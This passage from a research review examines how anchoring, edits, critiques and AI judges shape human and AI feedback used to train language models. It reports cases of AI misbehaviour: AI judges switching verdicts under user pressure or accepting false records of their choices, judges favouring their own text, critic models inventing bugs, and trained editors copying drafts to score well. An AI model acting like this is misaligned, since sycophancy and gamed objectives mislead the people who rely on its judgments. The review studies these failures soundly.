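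Whether that is too low depends on how good the advice is. If the person and the adviser are both right on average and make independent errors, the best weight on the advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If they are equally accurate, each answer should get a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, and someone who averages the two answers gives their own too much weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

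*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists moved about halfway from their own assessments towards an AI's, giving the AI an average weight of 0.51. A regression gave slightly more weight to the pathologists' first assessments than to the AI's. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. The researchers call the effect moderate anchoring, but a weight near 0.5 would be about right if the AI were as accurate as the pathologists, and too low if it were much more accurate.

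How an AI's advice is presented can affect how much weight people give it relative to their own first answer. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted sale prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They stayed closer to their own first estimates when they saw no explanation, while a standard explanation of how each input had affected the AI's prediction tended to move them towards that prediction.

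Some of people's apparent attachment to their first answer may come from the design of the response form. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants saw their first choice already selected when they returned to a question after the advice. Doing nothing kept that choice, so inertia could look like attachment, as in the mug experiments.

With yes-or-no answers, the weight of advice doesn't distinguish between someone who is rightly confident and someone who is stubborn. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer, how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and how often they end up right after initially disagreeing with the AI. Someone who always defers scores 0% on the second measure, while someone who never changes their mind scores 100% on it but does badly on the third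 if the AI is usually right.

### A past choice as a reference point

People can be attached to their first answer only if they remember what they chose. Wu's choice-blindness experiment casts some doubt on whether they do. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons between two AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed a response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps.

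Wu used AI raters, followed by manual checks, to classify what people wrote in the other cases. In 42 cases, the justification fitted the response on the screen. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for being "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. In 69 cases, the justification fitted the response the person had originally chosen. The remaining 71 justifications were too vague to classify.

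Most people did not object, but fewer clearly changed their minds than gave a justification that still fitted their original choice. Many may have had only a weak preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels just 56% of the time. The page also hid the other response, which made the swap harder to spot.

The experiment changed only what people saw afterwards, not the stored preferences. It therefore doesn't show that annotators would let false labels into a training set, since ordinary annotation rarely asks them to confirm a choice on a later page. In Wu's separate test of corrupted training labels, mislabelling close pairs did more damage than mislabelling clear ones. Wu suggests that people are also least likely to notice a swap between close pairs. If so, the most harmful errors in an annotation tool could be the ones annotators are least likely to notice.

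When people answer first, seeing a record of their answer could therefore matter as much as remembering it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between faces, their choices were secretly swapped, and the swaps carried over into their later choices. The experiment with AI responses didn't test for this carryover. If it also happens with AI responses, showing raters their earlier verdicts would encourage them to repeat those verdicts, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this problem by hiding earlier choices when people repeated their comparisons.

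### Raters who solve the problem first

There seems to be no published experiment in which people write or solve something themselves and then choose between two AI responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues came closest by having labelers interpret each summary before seeing the post, but they didn't compare this with having labelers judge straight away. The results from the radiologists and the meal task are about accepting a single suggestion, and it is a guess that they also apply to preference pairs.

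A simple model shows what such an experiment might find. Suppose that one of two responses to a maths problem is right, and that raters who just read them pick the right one 60% of the time. Now they solve the problem first and choose the response that matches their answer. If their answer matches neither, they fall back on reading, with the same 60% accuracy. Let s be the chance that they solve the problem and m the chance that a wrong attempt matches the wrong response. Then:

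accuracy = s + (1 − s) × (1 − m) × 0.6

With m at 50%, raters who solve 70% of the problems choose correctly 79% of the time, so trying the problem first helps a lot. Raters who solve only 30% choose correctly 51% of the time, which is worse than if they hadn't tried. The break-even success rate is about 43%. It is higher when people and models tend to make the same mistakes, because raters then take a shared mistake as confirmation.

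The model assumes that raters always trust their own answers. If raters instead read the responses carefully and notice mistakes in their own answers, answering first could only help.

A request for an essay or advice has no single correct answer. A rater's own draft could still show them what a good response needs to cover, much as a reference can in joint evaluation. The rater could also treat the draft as a standard and mark down a response for omitting a point they happened to include. To check which had happened, an experiment would need judges who hadn't written anything.

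### AI judges with an answer in hand

Developers have been quicker to try this with AI judges. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, helped establish the use of language models as judges. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the MT-Bench paper's three methods as comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference answer. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the 2023 paper found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat.

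A judge can produce its own reference answer. One prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) instructs an AI judge to solve maths problems itself and check the answers before it picks a winner. The model of human raters above applies here too, so solving the problem first should help when the judge can usually do so correctly and hurt when it makes the same mistakes as the models it judges. Shared mistakes seem especially likely if the judge and the candidates are versions of the same model.

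*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes evidence that AI judges recognise and favour their own text, partly because they prefer familiar text. When answers are open-ended, a judge that writes its own answer first might therefore also reward candidates for resembling it.

A gold answer avoids these problems if it is right. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an AI judge marked models' responses to short factual questions against gold answers. It agreed with a human annotator 98.0% of the time on questions with one answer and 99.3% on questions with several. This task is much easier than judging which of two essays is better, because the judge mainly checks whether two short answers mean the same thing. The human followed the same guidelines, so a mistake in a gold answer could have misled both without lowering their agreement.

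AI judges can also defer to people. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two responses, then told them in a neutral tone that they had preferred the other one. Nine of the models almost never accepted this false claim, but some were relying on the reasoning they had written with their first choice. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give only its choice, its rate of accepting the claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

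Social pressure changed AI judges' choices much more often than a false record of those choices did. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but argued that the other response was much better, the typical judge switched in 91% of cases. Answering first therefore does little to stop an AI judge from changing its answer if it later sees a user's opinion.

### Deference or attachment

The table uses the two experiments on the timing of advice to make a rough comparison of these drawbacks. It gives accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. The radiologists' figures cover the findings experts were most likely to agree on. For the meal task, the figures for correct advice are estimates from the published averages, and "delayed" covers all three designs.

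| Task | AI right, advice at once | AI right, advice delayed | AI wrong, advice at once | AI wrong, advice delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Meals | about 72% | about 67% | 8% | 27% |

In both tasks, delaying the advice improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right. These figures imply that a delay improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time in the meal task, or about 33% of the time for the X-rays. The simulated AI in the meal task was wrong 25% of the time, close to the threshold, which is why the order made almost no difference overall. The radiologists' AI was wrong only 6% of the time, so showing its advice immediately was probably better for accuracy. The differences are small enough that these thresholds could be quite inaccurate.

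When judgments go into a test or a training set, it also matters whether the judges make the same mistakes. People who defer to a model all repeat its mistakes, so adding more judges doesn't correct them, and the model's score rises, as GPT-4's did. People who stick to their own first answers make at least somewhat different mistakes from one another, and a majority vote can remove many of them. Five stubborn judges may therefore produce better labels than five deferential ones, even if the stubborn judges are slightly less accurate individually.

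This favours asking people to answer first when the purpose is to evaluate or train the model that gives the advice. Answering first also leaves a record of people's initial answers, which developers need to measure how much people change their answers after seeing the model's and whether the changes are improvements. When a hospital only needs the right diagnosis and the AI is usually right, the argument for showing its answer first is much stronger.

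## Editing the model's draft

People who see an AI's answer before they have formed their own view tend to accept much of it. Someone editing the answer goes further and builds the final text from it. Developers value edits as training data because people produce them while working with writing and coding assistants. An edit also seems to show that the revised text is better than the draft.

### From an edit to a preference pair

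An editor's task is to improve the draft, so Berger and colleagues treat the edited text and the draft as a preference pair, although nobody has chosen between them.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) that the two responses in an ordinary pair may be equally bad and may differ in several ways at once. An editor can write something better than anything the model offered. The edit also usually keeps most of the draft's words, so the changes show what the editor objected to.

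This works only if editing improves the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues took their training data from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), which tested whether it does. Eighteen writers with formal training made about 8,000 edits to paragraphs by three language models, then scored the original and edited versions of each paragraph on a 10-point scale. They were grading their own work, so their scores are weak evidence that the edits helped. There is better evidence in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that creative writing experts also preferred the edited versions to the originals.

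Editors sometimes change text that was already good. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters edited human and machine translations in a blind study. From German to English, they changed 37 of 150 machine segments and a significantly smaller share of the human ones. From German to Italian, they changed more human segments than machine ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of these changes were probably matters of taste, but a preference pair records those the same way as corrected mistakes.

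If the editor changes nothing, there is no edited version to pair with the draft. In *DivEMT* (2022), translators left about 25% of Google Translate's sentences unedited in Dutch and Italian, but only 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. An editor may leave a sentence unchanged because it is perfect or because they are in a hurry.

### Three ways to train on one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from the same edit. Suppose an assistant drafts the email "I hope you are doing well. Please utilise this form." The user changes it to "Please use this form."

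- **Imitation.** The developer trains the model to make the edited text more probable. The draft isn't used.
- **Preference.** The developer trains the model to favour the edited text over the draft. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.
- **Cost.** The developer counts the changes. The user deleted six words and replaced one, so the edit distance is 7, or 0.7 per word of the draft. A second model learns to predict this cost for any response, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write responses that need little editing.

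DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. Let the gain of a text be the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability in the frozen copy. Then:

P(edit beats draft) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [gain of edit − gain of draft]))

The developer sets the scaling factor β. If training doubles the probability of both texts, the imitation loss improves because the edited text has become more probable. In DPO the two gains cancel, and the predicted preference stays at 50%.

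Scoring an edit only by its edit distance loses other information. Deleting the greeting added six words to the distance. Correcting a wrong date as well would have added only one, though the date probably matters more. But a method that minimizes edit distance can learn from an unedited draft, which has a distance of zero, while DPO gets no training signal from a pair of identical texts.

### Combining imitation and preference

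Berger and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in translation. They had machine translations and professional corrections for 7,000 English sentences translated into German and 9,290 translated into Russian. Editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, so only about 4,000 Russian examples contained a preference.

They trained a language model called Tower-Base on these edits in several ways. For preference training, they used a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the edit and the draft instead of widening it without limit. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric, computed without reference translations, and how often the model assigned the edit a higher probability than the draft.

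| Text or training method | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Edit more probable than draft, German | Edit more probable than draft, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the data | 92.78 | 93.07 | – | – |
| Human edits in the data | 95.55 | 95.29 | – | – |
| Model before training | 94.33 | 85.50 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Imitation only | 95.63 | 95.29 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Preference only | 95.87 | 89.65 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
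| Imitation, then preference | 95.87 | 95.62 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Imitation, then both together | 95.91 | 95.85 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

Imitation followed by preference training generally did best, but its advantage over preference training alone was tiny in German on this metric. A larger version of the metric showed a clearer gain, from 97.18 to 97.48. In Russian, the untrained model often translated its own instructions and ignored the sentence it was supposed to translate. Preference training can rank two translations without making either likely, so it didn't teach the model the task.

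Training the model to imitate the edits also made the drafts more probable, although it never trained on them, because drafts and edits share so many words. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose even more than the edits' did. Preference training widened the gap between edits and drafts, but even the best German model still assigned the draft a higher probability than the edit in 30% of test pairs.

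No people judged the new translations. The researchers also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which could have inflated the scores on that metric. A separate metric, MetricX, gave broadly the same ranking.

### Edited responses in Llama 3 and Seed1.5-VL

Meta used edits on a larger scale for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared responses from two different models and rated how much better the chosen one was. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three responses, which Meta ranked as edited > chosen > rejected and used to train its reward model.

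That ranking implies three preference pairs, but the annotator made only one of the choices. Meta discarded ordinary pairs in which the chosen response was only "slightly" or "marginally" better. These ratings cover only the original two responses, so they don't show whether an edit barely improved the response.

Some developers make preference pairs by inserting errors into good responses. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, cites several studies in which reward models trained on such pairs generalised poorly, because they tended to learn the patterns that distinguish edited from original text. The Seed team instead generated several responses to questions with known answers and ranked them by correctness and format.

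The edited text is the worse one in those artificial pairs but the better one in a post-edit. In both cases, a reward model could learn to detect signs of editing rather than differences in quality. When people edit AI drafts, those signs might be a typo, a contraction or a missing em dash.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on the creative writers' edits. The best one agreed with human judgments on 74% of a benchmark of 4,729 pairs, while leading language models hardly beat chance. But it is hard to rule out that this reward model only recognised human writing, because up to about half of the pairs compared AI text with text that a person had written or edited. If judges always preferred the human side, a model that could only recognise human writing, and guessed on the other pairs, would score up to 76%.

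In a separate, more reassuring test, nine experienced writers compared texts that had all come from AI, so there was no human editing to detect. They agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point.

For the human part of its data, the Seed team asked annotators to rank several responses and pick the one that needed the least editing. The latest reward model had already filled in a suggested ranking. The report credits these suggestions with making evaluations more consistent and objective. We would expect more consistency, but the experiments with suggested labels show that people can also become more consistent by deferring to the model. If the annotators did so here, the old reward model's mistakes passed into the data for the new one.

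### The balance equation

Developers who treat edits as preferences usually fit a Bradley–Terry model or use DPO, which is based on the same formula. The formula describes a judge choosing between two texts, which isn't what an editor does. Misra and colleagues work out what would have to be true of editors for the formula to apply.

Let q(y → y′) be the chance that a user who receives draft y turns it into y′, and let π*(y) be the chance that an ideal policy writes y. Both depend on the prompt, which I omit from the notation.

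q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

Under what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, if the ideal policy would write y′ three times as often as y, users must be three times as likely to turn y into y′ as to turn y′ into y. Users can sometimes make a text worse, but their edits must favour better texts in exactly the ratio set by the ideal policy.

The ideal policy, π*, produces outputs that need little editing without moving too far from the model that wrote the drafts. Let π₀ be that model, c(y) the average amount of editing that an output y needs, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Then π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(−c(y)/β).

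The Bradley–Terry formula follows in four steps.

1. Texts y and y′ can end up as a pair in two ways. The model drafts y and the user turns it into y′, which has probability π₀(y) × q(y → y′), or the reverse happens, with probability π₀(y′) × q(y′ → y).
2. The chance that y′ is the edited, and so preferred, version is the first probability divided by the sum of both:
   P(y′ beats y) = 1 / (1 + [π₀(y′) × q(y′ → y)] / [π₀(y) × q(y → y′)])
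3. The balance equation lets us replace q(y′ → y) / q(y → y′) with π*(y) / π*(y′).
4. Substituting the definition of π* cancels the π₀ terms and leaves:
   P(y′ beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[c(y) − c(y′)] / β))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score of −c(y)/β for each text, so a text scores higher if it needs less editing. (The paper's last line omits the division by β.)

### Why small edits can mislead imitation

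Nothing in the balance equation requires users to fix everything at once. Take three versions of the email. Version A has the greeting and "utilise", version B drops the greeting, and version C also replaces "utilise" with "use". Suppose users mostly make one change at a time or none:

| Draft (invented) | Ends as A | Ends as B | Ends as C | Share of model's drafts | Share of final texts | Ideal policy |
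|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 30% | 3% | 80% | 55% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 15% | 34% | 30% |
| C | 0.5% | 15% | 84.5% | 5% | 11% | 60% |

These numbers satisfy the balance equation. For example, users turn A into B three times as readily as B into A, and the ideal policy writes B three times as often as A. The numbers also fit the definition of the ideal policy if we measure costs in words and set β to about 0.4.

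A model that imitates the final texts will write version A 55% of the time. That is better than 80%, but far from the ideal 10%, and more data of the same kind won't help. Most final texts still have the greeting because most drafts had it.

Pairwise learning uses the direction of the edits. Among pairs of A and B, B is the edited version 16 times as often as A. Among pairs of B and C, C is the edited version 6 times as often as B. Together, these imply odds of 96 to 1 for C over A, even if users rarely edit A directly into C. Multiplying the model's original shares by 1, 16 and 96 gives 80, 240 and 480, or 10%, 30% and 60% of the total. DPO would therefore recover the ideal policy with enough data and a scaling factor of 1.

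Misra and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their error bound for imitation includes a term that more data doesn't remove. That term grows with the distance between the original model and the ideal policy, and shrinks if users are more likely to go straight to the best response. The bound for DPO has no such term, but DPO may need far more data if the drafts and edits cover too few of the responses that matter.

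Pairwise learning from drafts and their edited versions can correct only the flaws that some users fix. If every draft opened with a greeting and nobody deleted it, both texts in every pair would have it, and no pair would show that it was unwanted.

### Editing habits that break the equation

Suppose a user adds a ten-word sentence to every draft. These edits turn short texts into longer ones but never the reverse, so the balance equation requires the ideal policy to prefer the longer text infinitely strongly. This contradicts the definition of the ideal policy, under which no draft is better than any other because they all need the same ten words of editing. A reward model trained on these edits would learn that longer is better.

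Editors sometimes lengthen texts. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, edits that supplied missing detail typically made the text longer, although other edits cut needless explanation. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) reports that edited translations averaged 21.77 tokens (words or punctuation marks) per line, compared with 21.10 for the machine drafts. The human reference translation averaged 21.76, so the editors may only have restored what the machine had left out.

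The equation also fails when users' edits form a cycle. If users tend to turn a formal email into a friendly one, a friendly one into a brief one, and a brief one into a formal one, no single ideal policy can match all three tendencies. Cyclic preferences cause the same problem for the Bradley–Terry model.

To test the equation on real users, researchers would have to give some of them the improved version as a draft and see how often they change it back. Ordinary usage logs contain few such cases, because an improved text is rarely given to another user as a draft.

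### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested their theory on summaries and emails, using language models in place of human users. A small Llama model wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them to suit hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "professional greeting". A "strong" user applied every preference at once, while a "weak" user applied a random selection. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each kind of user.

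The researchers then measured how much the strong user changed each trained model's responses. The table gives edit distance per response token, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
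| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked well with the strong user's edits and hardly at all with the weak user's, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than imitation with the weak user's edits. But when a different language model played the user at test time, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for DPO.

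The theory doesn't explain why training with DPO on the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training. DPO models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition. They didn't test the cost method, because it was too hard to implement.

Combining imitation with DPO gave by far the best summaries, which agrees with Berger and colleagues' findings in translation. For emails, the combination was no better than DPO alone, and with the weak user's edits it was clearly worse. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work, so it is unclear whether people's edits come close to satisfying the balance equation.

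### How close edits stay to the draft

Research on translation suggests that people's edits leave much of the draft in place. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations that people wrote from scratch, using three datasets. One of his measures was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

In all six comparisons, the machine output had the least variety, the edited versions had more, and the translations from scratch had the most. For English subtitles translated into German, the machine output had 10.9% less variety than the translation from scratch, and the edited version had 3.9% less. In the five comparisons where editors had started from the same machine systems, the gap in variety between their versions and the translations from scratch was between about a fifth and 70% as large as the machine output's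 gap. These edited versions also tended to follow the source language's word order more closely than the translations from scratch did.

Toral attributes this to priming by the machine's draft, which would make it a kind of anchoring effect. The editors' instructions may also explain part of it. In two of the three datasets they edited only lightly, and for one of these they were told to make the minimum changes needed for an acceptable translation. The groups also differed in other ways. Professionals edited the subtitles, while the people who translated them from scratch may have been volunteers.

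Staying close to the draft doesn't necessarily make a translation worse. Toral cites one study in which 63% of choices favoured translations written from scratch over edited drafts, and another in which crowd workers preferred the edited drafts in all three languages tested.

Baumler and colleagues found a similar pattern when people used a modern language model for tasks where they care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each of the 81 participants wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing AI drafts. The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognise authors.

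Editing moved the texts away from the AI's style and towards the participants' own, but the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone (a standardised difference of 1.43). The edited texts also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their editors' unaided writing. Yet participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone.

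The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each person wrote only a few unaided texts, and those were for different tasks. Participants may also have noticed the remaining traces of AI style and not minded them. But if they didn't notice, a developer who trains a model to imitate their edits will teach it to keep a style that nobody chose. Preference training wouldn't directly reinforce those traces, but it couldn't remove them either, because both the draft and the edit contain them.

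Language models edit much more heavily than people. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in human draft translations, while language models changed between 87% and 99%. People were slightly more likely to revise a segment if it was very literal, while the models were less likely to revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that three language models all moved essays in the same direction, far from both the original drafts and the human-edited versions.

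These differences make language models doubtful substitutes for human editors, including in the experiments by Misra and colleagues. Their simulated strong user made changes totaling about 95% of the length of an untrained model's summary, which is closer to rewriting than to editing. Human users who change only a few words may be more like the simulated weak user, whose edits were much less useful for imitation.

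## Critique followed by revision

An edit shows what someone changed in a draft but not why. Developers can also collect the reasons by having someone critique the draft before a person or a model revises it. The critique may draw readers' attention to the flaws it mentions and away from those it omits. A revision based on a draft may also differ from it mainly in ways that matter, so the pair would give a cleaner training signal than two unrelated answers. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a wrong critique can still lead to a revision that stays close to the draft.

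In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, including the models' own, and to revise them in response. Later that year, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Since then, other teams have trained separate models to write critiques, hired people to write the critiques and revisions, or skipped the critique and had a stronger model revise the draft.

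### HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project with human critics and editors. NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries, and the data contain feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

1. Two different models answer the same prompt.
2. Three to five annotators read the two responses one after the other and write 2 to 10 sentences about each. The feedback opens with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators can look at both responses again before they finalise it.
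3. The researchers keep the feedback of the three annotators whose verdicts agree most.
4. Other people edit the response to follow that feedback. Responses that most annotators called perfect or not helpful skip this step, because a perfect response needs no edits and a useless one needs a complete rewrite.

Wang and colleagues say that seeing both responses calibrated the annotators and kept them from being too harsh about minor flaws. This is plausible because Hsee's torn dictionary cover also mattered less when people saw both dictionaries. But a contrast effect would make a mediocre response look worse beside a strong one, and the researchers deliberately used models that varied in size and ability. No condition had annotators criticise a response on its own, so the study didn't test the calibration claim directly.

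The agreement filter wouldn't reveal this kind of bias, because the annotators it compares had all read the same two responses. The other response may also have affected which drafts reached the editors, if it raised a verdict to "perfectly helpful" or lowered one to "not helpful". Researchers could test this by collecting feedback on the same response shown alone, beside a weaker one, and beside a stronger one.

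Early in Wang and colleagues' project, many editors ignored the critics' feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that the critics were right much more often than the editors, who had a reason to avoid changes that took more work. The researchers had the tasks redone and used the pairs of edits as training data, marking the edit that followed the feedback as the better one. A model trained on these pairs learns to follow critiques, which helps only if the critiques are right.

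### Copying the draft

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback and another to imitate human edits. The editing model returned the draft unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback identified clear problems. The human data contained no unchanged drafts. The model probably learned to copy because imitation training scores every token, and most tokens in a human edit come straight from the draft, so copying is an easy way to score well.

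To correct this, the researchers added preference pairs in which a proper edit beat an unchanged copy, alongside the pairs in which it beat an edit that ignored the feedback. They trained a reward model on both kinds of pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the plain copying stopped.

This fix could lead the editing model to spoil some good drafts. The training data left out perfect responses, and the reward model then penalised copying, so the editing model had no examples in which leaving a response alone was the right choice.

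### How much the critiques helped

Wang and colleagues applied the system to answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an NVIDIA model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, which has mostly easy prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has difficult ones.

| System | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained feedback model and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
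| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained editor without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Trained feedback model, original model as editor | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Original model as both critic and editor | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

The editor without feedback was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with the third row. Feedback raised the Arena-Hard score from 84.5 to 86.4 and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 67.4 to 64.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques help with difficult tasks but not with simple ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the margins of error on Arena-Hard are about ±1.5 points. Stopping the copying raised the Arena-Hard score by even less, from 86.4 to 87.0.

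The system did much more for a weaker model. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena-Hard.

Saunders and colleagues had already found that a critique adds little to a revision unless the critique is good. Their large models improved summaries more with a critique than without, but only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Spending the same effort on several direct revisions and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well. Small models gained nothing from revising. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that every model tested improved when it revised its answers using that system's critiques, but that critiques from a weaker judge often lowered performance.

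HelpSteer3 got its best result by revising eight answers per prompt, using 16 useful pieces of feedback for each, and having another model choose the winner. This scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 88.5 for choosing the best of 16 unrevised answers. Using a newer model to choose the winner raised the score to 92.7, slightly above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading model in March 2025.

People preferred the revised answers too, though the test was small. Of 44 valid comparisons with the original model, the full system did better in 16 and worse in 7, and 21 were about the same. If neither system were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The test also compared the full system with single answers, so some of the advantage may come from having several answers to choose from.

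Wang and colleagues then trained models to imitate the system's final answers. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena-Hard, but most of that rise could have come from imitating a better model rather than from critique and revision, because the drafts came from Nemotron, which scored 85.0 without any revision. When Nemotron learned from revisions of its own drafts, it gained 3.4 points.

### AI critiques shown to human judges

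OpenAI's early experiments with AI critiques mainly aimed to help people find errors. Saunders and colleagues had labelers look for flaws in summaries that answered a question about a text. Some labelers saw eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The researchers asked some writers to plant a subtle flaw in their summaries so that there would be known errors to find.

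Labelers who saw the critiques found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. But labelers with help produced more critiques of both kinds. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

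The critiques also made labelers rate the work lower. The average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of this fall was surely deserved, since the labelers had found more real flaws. In an earlier trial, however, labelers reported more flaws when they were shown more critiques: 0.74 per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The model had to produce a critique even for a perfect summary. A developer could therefore make one of two equally good responses lose by attaching critiques only to that response.

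Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people choose between two summaries, the task that produces preference pairs. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made choices significantly more accurate, while the improvement from AI critiques was small enough to be noise. If a critique changed someone's choice by revealing a flaw that all five people had missed, this standard would count the new choice as an error.

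In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, some from scratch and others starting from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. This second group often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own.

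Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques. Longer ones caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

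In another test, CriticGPT criticised answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious flaw. Second contractors who saw no critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which were probably worse to begin with, so the gap may come partly from this selection and partly from persuasion. Showing the critiques for only a random half of those answers would separate the two effects.

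McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may add new, consistent biases to the labels even as they remove others. Training separate models with and without critiques was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

One of their results is also relevant to gold answers. Contractors who compared critiques agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. This could be because the description helped them check the critiques, or because it led them all to reward any critique that mentioned that bug.

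### Evidence, verdicts and overreliance

More recent experiments have tested which parts of an AI's advice mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A critic model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output or none of it.

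The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the critic had low confidence. The critic was right on about 60% of them, less often than unassisted people.

- Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the critic was right. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% of people without help.
- People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the critic was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.
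- Seeing two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no significant difference whether the critic was right or wrong.

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. The full critique raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. This resembles the deference to suggested labels described earlier.

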